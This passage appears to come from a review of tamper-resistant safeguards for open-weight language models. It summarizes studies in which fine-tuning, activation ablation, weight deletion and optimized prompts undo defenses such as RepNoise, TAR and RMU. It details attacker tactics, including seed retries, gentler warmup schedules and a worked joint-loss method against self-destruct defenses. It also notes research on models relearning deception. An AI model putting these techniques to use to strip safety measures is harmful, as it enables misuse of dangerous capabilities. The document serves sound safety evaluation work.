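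Tamirisa and colleagues also compared RepNoise with other refusal defenses. After fine-tuning attacks, 74.5 percent of jailbreak attempts succeeded against the RepNoise model, compared with 72.5 percent against a model with ordinary refusal training. The comparison is rough because the two models were different (Llama 2 and Llama 3), but it was an early sign that RepNoise might not work outside its designers' own tests.

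### The same attacks, repeated five times

In December 2024 Qi and colleagues published *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, the most detailed re-test of the two defenses. The team included Nicholas Carlini, who had helped break the image defenses of 2018 and 2020, and Peter Henderson, who had first proposed self-destructing models.

The outside testers tried to be fair to the defenses. They downloaded the protected models that the designers had released, attacked them only by fine-tuning, as both papers had assumed attackers would, and checked their work with the designers. For TAR, they tested the biosecurity version, and their main results use a corrected model that TAR's designers had released in the meantime.

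In their first experiment, Qi and colleagues barely changed RepNoise's original test. Fine-tuning usually shuffles the training examples, but RepNoise's test code had shuffling turned off, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues turned it on and ran each attack five times, using a different random seed (the number that determines the order of the examples) each time. At the two stronger of the three attack settings, the worst of the five runs left the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one.

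TAR's results varied in the same way. The protected model began at about 25 percent on the biology questions. Its designers had reported that two of the three attacks failed completely and that the third reached about 45 percent. In the re-test, the highest score in five runs exceeded 60 percent for each of the three attacks, not far from the original Llama 3 model's 71 percent. The designers' figures for both defenses fell within the range of the five runs, so they were genuine, but each was a single result, and results varied widely between runs.

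Tamirisa and colleagues later found out why they had missed this. They had meant to vary the order of the examples, but a software library replaced their random seeds with its default. As a result, their tests included only orders that had already appeared in TAR's training, and some of the resistance they measured was specific to those orders.

*Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Zhang, 2025), an MIT master's thesis, reached a similar conclusion. It found that TAR made a model harder to tamper with than one without safeguards, but that the same attack could succeed from some random starting conditions and fail from others. An attacker could therefore retry from different starting conditions until the attack succeeded.

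Averages hide this problem. Suppose a defense holds 26 of 28 attacks to 25 percent accuracy but lets the other two reach 65 percent. The average is 27.9 percent, which looks like success, but an attacker who knows about those two attacks will use one of them. Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of TAR's 28 biosecurity attacks were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings. The two LoRA attacks worked but had little effect on the average.

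### New code, a new schedule and a new prompt

Qi and colleagues next changed details that a real attacker would change without much thought. They first replaced the designers' training programs with a widely used one from Hugging Face, keeping the data and main settings the same. The attacks on RepNoise became more consistent and left the protected model as vulnerable as the unprotected one. Attacks on TAR also became more stable.

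RepNoise's original test had a programming error that may explain part of the difference. The simulated attacker was supposed to learn to write harmful answers, but the code also trained it to reproduce the questions and the blank filler that pads short texts to a standard length. In addition, 75.3 percent of the test questions also appeared in the material used to train the defense and the attack, and it isn't clear which of the two this overlap helped. Qi and colleagues repeated the experiment with separate data for the defense, the attack and the test, and found no significant difference between the protected and unprotected models.

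For TAR, Qi and colleagues changed how the size of the training steps varied over the course of one of the designers' attacks, which had given erratic results. With step sizes that rose more gradually and then tapered off, the attack recovered most of the biology score in every run. They estimate that it took roughly 9 × 10¹⁷ operations, about the same as the original. If each of the four chips they used managed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a run would take around nine minutes. Their count leaves out some operations, so the real time would be somewhat longer, but still far less than it takes to train a model.

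The first released TAR model retained knowledge that the standard WMDP test missed, and a user could find it by chatting with the model, without any fine-tuning. The test presents a bare question and compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. The model scored 24 percent this way. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama 3's normal chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the full written answers, the score rose above 45 percent. Even with the bare question, adding the marker that normally opens a text raised the score to 39.8 percent.

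### The cost to the rest of the model

TAR's designers traced this weakness to their training data. The harmless material that TAR uses to preserve ordinary abilities contained much of the biology that the model was supposed to lose. They removed the biology, trained a new model by the same method and released it in October 2024. The corrected model scored between 24 and 28 percent in all four prompt formats that Qi and colleagues tried.

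But it had also lost the ability to discuss ordinary biology. When asked "What is microbiology?", it produced unrelated word fragments in several languages, mixed with pieces of code. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4o generate 100 biology questions and checked by hand that they were harmless. They then used an older model, GPT-2, to calculate the perplexity of the answers, which measures how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 4 means that, on average, the next token is as hard to guess as a choice among four equally likely options. The perplexity was 3.8 for the original Llama 3 model's answers, 5.0 for the first TAR model's, and 16.4 for the corrected model's. In the other prompt formats, the corrected model's perplexity ranged from 45 to 92.

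The damage extended well beyond biology. These scores are from before any attack, in percent.

| Test | Original Llama 3 | First TAR model | Corrected TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| School math (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Difficult reasoning (BBH) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
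| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

Qi and colleagues tried two prompt formats for each of these tests and reported the better result, so a poor choice of format doesn't explain the losses. TAR's designers had measured ordinary ability with MMLU and described the drop of about ten points as a modest trade-off. On GSM8K, where a model has to write out a solution rather than just pick a letter as in MMLU, the protected model often wrote nonsense.

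The last two rows show that TAR made the model worse at answering questions about dangerous biology but more willing to answer other harmful requests. The extra training may have weakened the model's original refusals.

A developer would not release a model that can't do school arithmetic or define an enzyme, so these results would count against TAR as a practical defense even if all the fine-tuning attacks had failed. They also make it harder to compare TAR's tamper resistance with that of other methods, because severe damage by itself makes a model harder to train into a dangerous one.

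### Why the original attacks failed

Qi and colleagues examined the failed attacks on TAR and found that in the first few training steps, the gradients became extremely large and the attacker's loss jumped. They suspect that these gradients changed the weights too much and broke the model before it could learn anything.

This explains why a more gradual start worked so well. It kept the first changes small, so the jump in the loss largely disappeared and the loss then fell smoothly toward zero. Like the obfuscated gradients of the image defenses, TAR seems to have disrupted the attacker's search more than it removed what the attacker was looking for.

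Tamirisa and colleagues read the evidence differently. They tracked how evenly the model spread its predictions during an attack and found that the predictions stayed close to completely random for about the first 200 steps. TAR's training rewards this, so they take it as proof that the method works as intended. The two accounts are compatible. TAR learned to keep simulated attackers stuck, but the way it did so seems to have depended on attackers starting at full speed. That dependence matters more to someone deciding whether to rely on TAR, because attackers choose their own starting speed.

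### What changed in TAR's revised paper

Tamirisa and colleagues accepted much of this criticism. They confirmed that results at 1,000 steps vary with the order of the data, explained the software problem, and reran their experiments with three seeds for each attack. They also scaled back the paper's claims.

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed resistance | Thousands of steps | Hundreds of steps |
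| Attacks tried | 28 | 26 |
| Usual length of an attack | 1,000 steps, some 5,000 | 500 steps |
| Biology score before attack | 24.0% | 28.1% |
| Average biology score after attack | 31.3% | 35.2% |

The captions changed in the same way. The first version says TAR "remains robust" to attacks much longer than those it trained against, while the revised version says it "can be robust" to them. Both versions show the same 1,000-step attack in which the loss never drops below 7, but the revision adds five repeats with different seeds. In all five, the loss stays high for 500 steps, and then the runs diverge.

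The average score after attack rose by only about four points, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the revised tests used shorter attacks on a different model. The defense therefore had an easier task and still did slightly worse on average. The five repeats varied only the order of the data, so they don't show how long TAR would last against an attack with a more gradual start.

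Some of TAR's benefit survived the corrections. Rehearsing attacks clearly made many standard attacks less effective. After tampering, the model averaged 35.2 percent with rehearsal and 61.6 percent without it, while a model with no defense averaged 70.5 percent. One attack had raised an early version's biology score to 58.7 percent, but it reached only 29.7 percent after the designers added a similar attack to the rehearsals.

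Tamirisa and colleagues suggested that future work could fix the weakness to LoRA in the same way. That may be true, but an attacker who finds a new variation after release can use it before the next repair. The researchers acknowledge that tamper resistance raises the initial cost of an attack but "can eventually be circumvented," and that it should supplement other protections.

In the original RepNoise paper, Rosati and colleagues warned that stronger training or more data could defeat the method, that it was sensitive to its settings, and that it could fail on harmful questions from a different source. They wrote that it should not yet be considered a comprehensive defense. These warnings don't cover the main finding of the re-test, in which Qi and colleagues broke RepNoise with the same data and within the same range of settings that the paper had reported as safe. Qi and colleagues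 still credit both teams with early progress and say the two methods may make attacks harder in some cases.

### Had the models forgotten anything?

RepNoise and the biosecurity version of TAR were both supposed to remove harmful information from the model. One way to check is to fine-tune the model on data that contains none of that information. If the dangerous ability returns, the information must still have been in the model.

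Both defenses failed this check. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples, and it went back to answering many harmful questions, whether the examples were ordinary instructions or taught it to be an obedient assistant. Rosati and colleagues had reported that RepNoise could withstand both kinds of attack, and the conflict may again come from how each team ran the training. TAR recovered much of its biology score after training on the same material its designers had used to preserve harmless abilities. In the designers' own test, much gentler training on economics texts had improved the model's economics but raised its biology score only from 28.1 to 30.1 percent. Light, unrelated fine-tuning may therefore leave the safeguard in place, while heavier fine-tuning removes it.

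Other unlearning methods had already failed similar checks. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared two of them with ordinary refusal training on the same 7-billion-parameter model. RMU fills the model's activations with noise when the subject is hazardous. Negative preference optimization (NPO) trains the model on hazardous answers as examples of what not to write. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where the unprotected model scored 64.4 percent.

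| What the researchers did | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuned on ten harmless examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Canceled certain directions in the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Deleted a small set of weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Added specially optimized text before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |

Training on ten examples with no hazardous content restored nearly all the dangerous biology knowledge that RMU had hidden, knowledge the examples themselves could not have taught. With 1,000 such examples, all three models recovered completely. The last three rows are stronger evidence that the knowledge was still there, because deleting weights, canceling activations or changing the prompt adds no new information to the model. RMU did worse than ordinary refusal training in all of these tests, although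 it was meant to remove knowledge that refusals leave in place.

The prompt attack also shows how much the choice of attack matters. Earlier tests had reported that a standard automated search for text that makes a model comply didn't work on RMU. Łucki and colleagues realized that RMU's noise was interfering with the search. They redesigned the search to find text that kept the model from recognizing the subject as hazardous, so the noise never started. Six questions were enough to develop text that worked across the test.

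RMU's designers, however, had intended it for models that users can reach only through a company's service, and had reported that fine-tuning could undo it. Some of the attacks used a copy of the model from before unlearning, which an attacker may not have, although Łucki and colleagues also found ways to do without it. A recovered test score doesn't always mean the model is usable, either. With some of the optimized text, the RMU model chose the right letters on multiple-choice questions but still couldn't hold a coherent conversation.

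In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger ruled out another explanation, that the attacker's data simply teaches the answers again. They fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the removed facts, then tested them on others that couldn't be inferred from the first set. With every unlearning method tested, the models regained at least 88 percent of their earlier accuracy on information learned in pretraining, as long as unlearning had left their other abilities largely intact. The methods included RMU, training on false versions of the facts, and gradient ascent, which raises the model's loss on the material to be forgotten.

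Che and colleagues tested the widest range, eight methods for removing capabilities. All eight were vulnerable to existing attacks to different degrees, according to Łucki and colleagues' summary of that work. The results for NPO also suggest that some methods remove more than others. NPO held up better than RMU against all four attacks in the table, which Łucki and colleagues take as a sign that it may reach deeper into the model. RMU did better when they tried to read answers directly from the model's intermediate layers, where they got 31.8 percent accuracy against RMU and 38.6 percent against NPO. NPO also lowered the model's general knowledge score by six points before any attack, compared with one point for RMU.

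These studies are slightly less independent than they look, since three researchers worked on both the Łucki and Qi papers. Still, Deeb and Roger reached the same conclusion with a different method, and TAR's designers reproduced the variation that Qi and colleagues found.

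## Have newer defenses held up under broader tests?

Newer defenses mostly haven't held up. During 2026, several research groups ran the same attacks on many defended models, instead of re-testing one or two defenses at a time. They could make nearly every model comply with harmful requests, and the models that resisted best had lost much of their general ability before the attacks.

### A wider range of attacks

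Hossain and colleagues made the broadest comparison, TamperBench, which covers 21 language models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama 3 8B that their designers published with built-in defenses. Of its nine attacks, two fine-tune the model on harmless data, six fine-tune it on various kinds of harmful data, and one changes the model's activations instead of its weights. For each pairing of model and attack, the researchers made 40 attempts and reported the most harmful one that stayed within the 10 percent limit on lost ability described earlier.

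For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.74. The worst-case scores for undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were between 0.86 and 0.90. When the researchers dropped the limit on lost ability and looked only for harmfulness, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59 to 18 percent.

TAR did best of the five published defenses, lowering the worst-case StrongREJECT score by 0.12 compared with undefended Llama 3. But the TAR model scored only about 18 percent on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45 percent for the original. Eight points of that loss came from misformatted answers and the rest from wrong answers. StrongREJECT scores also depend on how well an answer is written, so part of TAR's lower score may come from the model being less capable rather than safer.

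Another of the five, CRL, trains the model to keep its activations on harmful and harmless text apart. It helped against accidental weakening, with an average score of 0.26 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. Under deliberate attacks, both averaged 0.85. The other three generally failed to make the attacked model less harmful. One of them, latent adversarial training (LAT), trains a model while disturbing its activations. Stephen Casper worked on both LAT and TamperBench, so TamperBench was not a fully independent test of LAT.

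The researchers then built seven defenses themselves on three 8-billion-parameter models, using the settings that each defense's designers recommended. Under deliberate attacks, Booster, CRL, SDD and RSN-Tune (which protects the neurons most involved in refusals) ended within 0.04 of the undefended average for harmfulness on two of the models. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. T-Vaccine and CTRL (which curates the training data) reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46 percent to 7–9 percent, no better than guessing on questions with up to ten options. Those models still averaged 0.70 or more for harmfulness after the attacks.

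Several of these defenses were meant for weaker attackers, so Hossain and colleagues also tried a weaker attack, a short run in which only 2 percent of the examples were harmful. After they tuned two defenses against it, one of them, Booster, cut the post-attack score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama 3 8B. Under a full-strength LoRA attack, every version of both defenses scored at least 0.82. Booster can therefore be useful to a company that fine-tunes models for customers and expects a few harmful examples in their data.

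TamperBench has so far tested only defenses that protect refusals, not those that remove knowledge, and mostly on small models. In smaller searches on two larger undefended models, harmful fine-tuning reached 0.86 on the 32-billion-parameter model and 0.93 on the 70-billion-parameter model.

### Following an attack from start to finish

Zloczower and colleagues changed only how long the attack lasted. They applied six defenses (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to each of four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then attacked each defended model at three strengths, for a total of 72 runs. In each run, they trained the model on the same harmful examples three times and measured its harmfulness and general ability at 21 points along the way.

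In all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The StrongREJECT score rose by 0.372 on average, with individual rises between 0.022 and 0.520. On Llama 3.1, the strongest attack left the six defended models between 0.515 and 0.527, while the undefended model reached 0.528. These runs show how much the results varied elsewhere, all under the strongest attack:

| Defense and model | Harmfulness after attack | Ability before attack | Ability after attack |
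|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 | 0.393 | 45.1% | 53.7% |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.521 | 57.4% | 50.1% |
| VAA on Qwen3 | 0.241 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
| VAA on Zephyr | 0.069 at most | 42.5% | 37.8% |

Attacking Vaccine produced a model that was both more harmful and more capable than the released one. VAA on Zephyr was the clear exception, since its harmfulness never rose above 0.069 at any strength. However, the defense had already lowered Zephyr's general ability score by about 24 points, from 66.4 percent, before the attack began.

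The count of 72 out of 72 is less decisive than it sounds, because it treats a rise of 0.022 the same as one of 0.520. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack with only one random seed and one set of harmful data. They measured ability with 600 questions that they had also used to choose settings for four of the defenses. They adapted SAM-unlearning, which was designed to remove biology knowledge, to protect refusals, so its failure here is weak evidence of how well it serves its original purpose. They tested no defense like RepNoise, which tries to remove harmful information. Three passes through the data is still a short attack, so VAA on Zephyr might fail under a longer one.

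Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, also followed each attack over time, but combined the measurements into one number, the tamper resistance integral:

TRI = ∫ S(t) × C(t) dt

S(t) is the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong at step t, and C(t) is its average accuracy on three general tests. The integral adds up their product over the whole attack, and the published scores are scaled between 0 and 1. A model that resists the attack for 400 steps and then fails gets a better score than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state.

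The pair tested 11 models with attacks lasting 500 steps. Llama 3 with LAT scored 0.321, and undefended Llama 3.1 scored 0.316. Llama 3 with representation rerouting, which diverts the activations that lead to harmful answers, scored 0.297. Each test used only 100 questions, so these differences could easily be chance. The undefended model was also a slightly newer release. Two small models with no special defense, Phi-3-mini and Qwen3 1.7B, had the two highest scores, 0.358 and 0.334.

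TAR came last, with a score of 0.145 in the paper's table and 0.161 in its text. TAR's average S was 0.917, so it answered only about 8 percent of the biology questions correctly. Guessing would get 25 percent, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. Its average C was 0.144.

The product can give a useless model and a capable one nearly the same score. A model that guesses on every four-choice question gets about 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19, while one that correctly answers 70 percent of the dangerous questions and 65 percent of the general ones gets 0.30 × 0.65 = 0.195. Anyone using the score to judge a release would have to look at accuracy on the dangerous and general questions separately.

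### Attacks that need no training

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested whether an attacker needs to fine-tune a defended model. They applied the defenses TAR and SEAM to several models and tried two well-known attacks that involve no training. On Llama 3.1 8B, the more effective attack raised the success rate on BeaverTails, a public set of harmful requests, from 2 to 73 percent against SEAM and from 5 to 26 percent against TAR. It reached 85 percent against the undefended model.

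SEAM is weak here because it works by making harmful training damage the model, which can't deter an attacker who does no training. TAR appeared stronger, but its results were unstable. The paper reports both 33 and 77 percent for the same kind of attack on TAR with another set of requests, and 83 percent on BeaverTails in a separate experiment. TAR also lowered the model's MMLU score from 68 to 47 percent.

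These rates count a request as answered if any of up to 96 attempts worked, so they apply to a persistent attacker. With one attempt per request, chosen in advance using other requests, the success rate on BeaverTails was 58 percent against SEAM and 6 percent against TAR.

A second study, *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, reached a similar conclusion with three models, one of which had a self-destructive safeguard. Methods that need no training substantially increased harmful answers on the study's safety tests.

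Kuo and colleagues also proposed a defense, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates one of these attacks during training. On a 1-billion-parameter model, ART alone reduced that attack's success from 93 to 49 percent. Adding it to SEAM reduced success from 80 to 64 percent, and adding it to TAR from 76 to 55 percent. ART alone also made the model refuse 11 percent of harmless requests, up from none. On Llama 3.1 8B, ART alone gave no protection against fine-tuning, which succeeded about 77 percent of the time with or without it. Combining ART with TAR worked better, with fine-tuning succeeding 43 percent of the time and the training-free attack 67 percent. Kuo and colleagues ran these tests themselves.

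Two more recent defenses also focus on attacks that involve no training. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (September 2026) plants a false signal so that the attacker removes the wrong component of the model. Its designers assumed that the attacker would not fine-tune. When they let the attacker adapt to the defense, the attack success rate climbed back to 65 percent, according to a later summary by Mark Russinovich of Microsoft. *INSEP* (November 2026) instead weakens the signal that attackers use to find the component responsible for refusals. Its designers combined three random seeds for training the defense with three for the attack, a precaution that the original tests of RepNoise and TAR did not take.

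### Decoy answers

Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, assumes that the attacker will succeed in removing refusals and tries to make the resulting answers untrustworthy. During training, the defender repeatedly simulates the removal and teaches the model, in that state, to answer dangerous requests fluently but with a critical detail wrong. The defender also trains the model to keep refusing in its normal state and otherwise behave as before.

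Russinovich tested whether a model can learn such a split by training one to produce a fixed, harmless marker phrase only when its refusals had been removed. The model produced the phrase in 0.55 percent of answers before an attack and 99.98 percent afterward. With ordinary training on the same phrase instead, the rate fell from 78 percent before the attack to 0.14 percent afterward.

Seven of the eight models in the main study met criteria set in advance. After an attack, 51 to 90 percent of their answers to dangerous requests contained a flaw that would make the procedure fail. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than for attacked models without the defense. StrongREJECT scores barely reflect the difference, because StrongREJECT doesn't check whether an answer is correct. On one set of requests, the attacked Qwen3-14B scored 0.74 with the defense and 0.79 without it, although 91 percent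 of its answers had fatal flaws with the defense and 32 percent without. A benchmark such as TamperBench would probably count this defense as a failure.

An attacker can recover some of the correct information. By combining 64 answers to each request, Russinovich reconstructed a fully usable procedure for 8.3 percent of the requests tested on Qwen3-14B and 62.5 percent on the larger Qwen3.5-27B. Fine-tuning on another model's hazardous answers also greatly weakened the defense. On Qwen3-14B, it lowered the share of fatally flawed answers from 83 to 30 percent and raised the share of correct critical details from 16 to 38 percent. An attacked model without the defense got about 52 percent of those details right. Fine-tuning on harmless material lowered the share of flawed answers to 42 percent but left the share of correct details at about 16 percent, because the answers mostly became vaguer.

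GPT-4.1 judged which answers were flawed. A human expert confirmed 86 percent of the fatal flaws it found, but also found flaws in many answers that GPT-4.1 had passed. Correcting for these errors roughly halved the estimated benefit. Only Russinovich has tested the defense, and he has released no defended model for others to attack.

The method could also give confident falsehoods to someone who innocently downloads an altered copy. In one audit, 6.9 percent of the defended models' outputs were potentially more hazardous than a correct answer, compared with 1.3 percent of naturally flawed outputs from undefended models. The defense works only for a model's first release, because an attacker who can get an undefended copy has no need to attack the defended one.

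### Other defenses from 2026

The other recent proposals mostly extend older ideas, and their evidence comes from their own designers. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) tested Vaccine, Booster and a combination of the two. All three versions refused every harmful request before the attack. Afterward, the combination refused 20 percent, Vaccine alone 30 percent and Booster alone 50 percent, although an OpenAI moderation tool rated the combination's answers the least harmful.

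*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) measured how quickly models relearned deception after training had removed it. In one hardened model, deceptive answers stayed at about 4 percent after retraining on ten examples but rose to about 84 percent after 25. In a second, they reached 24 percent after 25 examples, about half the level without hardening. An attacker could easily collect that many examples.

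A more ambitious aim is to stop a model from acquiring an ability from material the defender has never seen. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) tests this with no overlap between the defender's data and the attacker's, which is closer to the real situation than most tests of unlearning. Results in such tests depend heavily on the choice of data. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that a model could appear robust when the attacker trained only on material the model was supposed to keep, yet recover most of the forgotten content once the attacker also had some of the forgotten material.

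*Gradient Immunity* (2026) avoids part of the problem by protecting a small, safety-critical part of the weights, for example with encryption. It excludes attacks that delete, bypass or replace the protected part, arguing that these take far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. The results therefore don't apply to a model whose weights are all open.

Rehearsal also remains popular. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (June 2026) strengthens the simulated attacker and reports a lower attack success rate than every rival defense it tested on three sets of harmful requests. Stronger simulated attacks also helped adversarial training on images, but there the attacker could change each image only up to a fixed limit.

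### Delay, damage or no measurable effect

Kuo and colleagues ran the same fine-tuning attack on an undefended Llama 3.1 8B and on five defended versions. After the attack, the undefended model complied with 76.6 percent of harmful requests, compared with 75.8 percent for RepNoise, 73.4 for SEAM, 71.8 for Booster, 56.8 for Vaccine and 50.4 for TAR. These figures measure only compliance, so they could miss some of the damage that SEAM is meant to do to an attacker's model.

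The table combines these results with the other 2026 tests by outside researchers.

| Defense | Effect on deliberate fine-tuning attacks | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| TAR | Some resistance on Llama models, with severe damage before any attack | Hossain and colleagues, Kuo and colleagues, Dahlgren and Muhamed |
| Vaccine | Some resistance in one study, none left after longer training on the same model in another | Kuo and colleagues, Zloczower and colleagues |
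| Booster | Strong on one model if few examples are harmful, otherwise little | Hossain and colleagues, Kuo and colleagues, Zloczower and colleagues |
| VAA | Held on Zephyr, spoiled the attacked Qwen3, made almost no difference on Llama 3.1 | Zloczower and colleagues |
| CTRAP | Slightly spoiled the attacked Zephyr, made almost no difference on Llama 3.1 | Zloczower and colleagues |
| T-Vaccine, CTRL | Ruined the Llama models before any attack, and they still became harmful | Hossain and colleagues |
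| SDD | Little or none in most tests | Hossain and colleagues, Zloczower and colleagues |
| CRL, RSN-Tune | Little or none | Hossain and colleagues |
| RepNoise, SEAM | Little or none | Kuo and colleagues |

Some of these defenses may not meaningfully delay an attack. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that most of them do, but in most of their runs harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over the same range of training as in the undefended model. Casper and colleagues write that attackers have consistently undone the best fine-tuning and unlearning methods within dozens of training steps. TAR has the best evidence of a real delay, but it damages the model so much that a developer could hardly release it.

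Making a model lose its general ability when an attacker fine-tunes it has proved just as difficult. CTRAP was designed to do this, but a Zephyr model defended with it lost only about 7 points of general ability after the attack. The largest loss among the reported runs was 20 points, on Qwen3 defended with VAA, which was designed instead to keep the model refusing.

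## Are defenses tested against attackers who adapt?

Designers rarely test their defenses against attackers who adapt. They usually run a fixed set of standard fine-tuning attacks, and outsiders have found many of the most serious failures. Two defenses from 2026 are exceptions, because their designers also attacked them using knowledge of how the defenses work. No outsider is known to have re-tested either one.

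### What designers and outsiders have run

In this table, an attack counts as built for a defense if its designers based it on how that defense works, rather than only changing the settings of a standard attack.

| Defense | Attacks its designers ran | Any built for this defense? | Outside re-tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLAC | Fine-tuning for up to 1,000 steps | No | Tamirisa and colleagues, on an adapted version |
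| RMU | A standard prompt search, which failed, and fine-tuning, which undid the defense | No | Łucki and colleagues, Deeb and Roger, Tamirisa and colleagues |
| Vaccine | Fixed fine-tuning runs on partly harmful data | No | Rosati and colleagues, Kuo and colleagues, Zloczower and colleagues |
| Booster | Fixed fine-tuning runs on partly harmful data | No | Hossain and colleagues, Kuo and colleagues, Zloczower and colleagues |
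| RepNoise | Fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, and on harmless data | No | Qi and colleagues, Tamirisa and colleagues, Kuo and colleagues |
| TAR | 26 attacks of 500 steps (28 in the first version, some of 5,000 steps) | Partly | Qi and colleagues, Zhang, Hossain and colleagues, Kuo and colleagues, Dahlgren and Muhamed |
| Decoy Direction Optimization | Removing the component behind refusals, without fine-tuning | Yes | None known |
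| Fool's Gold | Removing that component, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning, and combining up to 64 answers | Yes | None known |

These eight are not a random sample, but Zloczower and colleagues describe the same practice across the field. In a typical paper, the attack is one prescribed fine-tuning run with a fixed loss, amount of data and range of settings. Rosati and colleagues acknowledged this limit in their RepNoise paper, where they left adaptive attacks to future work and called for tests closer to the worst case.

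TAR is a borderline case. Tamirisa and colleagues tested it with an attack that switches between forbidden and harmless texts partway through training. This attack had broken an early version of TAR, but they had since trained TAR against a similar one, so the final test mainly showed whether that repair had worked. Testing the finished defense requires an attack designed after the last repair.

Some of the outside re-tests are also less thorough than they look. Rosati's group tested Vaccine, and Tamirisa's group tested RepNoise and RMU, as baselines for their own new methods. Researchers proposing a new defense have little reason to study how an older one works, and they benefit if it does badly. The older method may also need to be adapted. MLAC was designed for a small classifier, and Tamirisa's group had to modify it substantially for Llama 3. After attack, their version scored 50.6 percent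 on dangerous biology questions, compared with 35.2 percent for TAR. The higher score could reflect a weakness in MLAC itself or in the adaptation.

### Thousands of examples, hundreds of steps

Casper and colleagues write that designers of defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but that the best result outside testers have confirmed is resistance to several hundred training steps.

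This comparison counts examples on one side and training steps on the other. Each step processes a batch of examples, and batch sizes vary. Most of TAR's test attacks used 64 examples per step, so 500 steps covered 32,000 examples. Zloczower's group used eight per step, so 500 steps would cover only 4,000. So at TAR's batch size, "tens of thousands of examples" and "several hundred steps" can be the same amount of training. Hossain and colleagues restate the finding in steps on both sides, which makes the gap look larger than the original wording supports.

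Direct comparisons are better evidence that the gap is real. After Qi's group re-tested TAR, TAR's designers reduced the number of fine-tuning steps they claimed it could withstand from thousands to hundreds. RepNoise failed within the range of settings its designers had reported as safe.

The finding covers safety fine-tuning and unlearning, which are applied after pretraining, but not pretraining data filtering, which Casper's group discusses separately. The group cites 13 studies for the outside results, but only three of them concern methods designed to resist tampering, and it presents the figure as true to the best of its knowledge. The assessment doesn't come only from critics of these defenses, since the co-authors include Peter Henderson, Frank Rudzicz and Dan Hendrycks, who helped design MLAC, RepNoise and TAR respectively.

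### What an attacker can adapt

An attacker with the weights can choose the training data, the objective, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), the step-size schedule and the length of training, and can retry as often as they like. Researchers running an adaptive test have to give the attacker all of these freedoms or state which ones they withhold.

Earlier re-tests show how much each choice left to the attacker matters. Fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples undid much of RepNoise's protection, a gentler training schedule defeated TAR, and repeating the same attack five times exposed weaknesses in both. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that defenses that train a model under disturbances, as Vaccine does, also become less effective as the share of harmful data rises. Tests that use only small shares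 of harmful data won't reveal this decline.

The choice of objective matters most for self-destruction defenses. The earlier example of SEAM had a harmful gradient of length 2, an ordinary gradient of length 3 and a cosine of −0.8 between them. A step of length 0.2 straight down the harmful gradient lowered the harmful loss by 0.4 and raised the ordinary loss by 0.48. But an attacker can train on both losses at once and step in the direction halfway between the two downhill directions. If a and b are unit vectors along the gradients, then

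‖a + b‖ = √(2 + 2 × (−0.8)) ≈ 0.63,

and a step of length 0.2 changes the losses by

harmful: −0.2 × 2 × (1 − 0.8) / 0.63 ≈ −0.13
ordinary: −0.2 × 3 × (1 − 0.8) / 0.63 ≈ −0.19.

Both losses now fall, so the model no longer destroys itself. The attacker needs about three times as many steps to make the same progress, at least while the gradients keep roughly this relationship. This approach would fail only if the gradients were perfectly opposed. A test of self-destruction in which the attacker trains only on harmful data therefore leaves out an obvious response.

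The result also depends on the attacker's outside resources. Russinovich expected attackers of Fool's Gold to collect many answers and take a vote on each detail. The training examples therefore falsify one critical detail per procedure, with the same wrong value each time, so that a vote would tend to pick the error. With a perfect checker that only marks details right or wrong, attackers would fully recover the procedure for 41.7 percent of requests on Qwen3-14B, up from 8.3 percent. The study excludes attackers who already have a separate source of correct answers.

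### A wide search or a purpose-built attack

Hossain's group ran a wide search, with 7,560 attack attempts across their 21 models. Software chose the settings for each attempt, but the attacks were standard.

Qi's group instead designed their gentler schedule around a weakness in TAR, the instability of its first few training steps. This depended more on understanding the defense than on doing a large number of runs.

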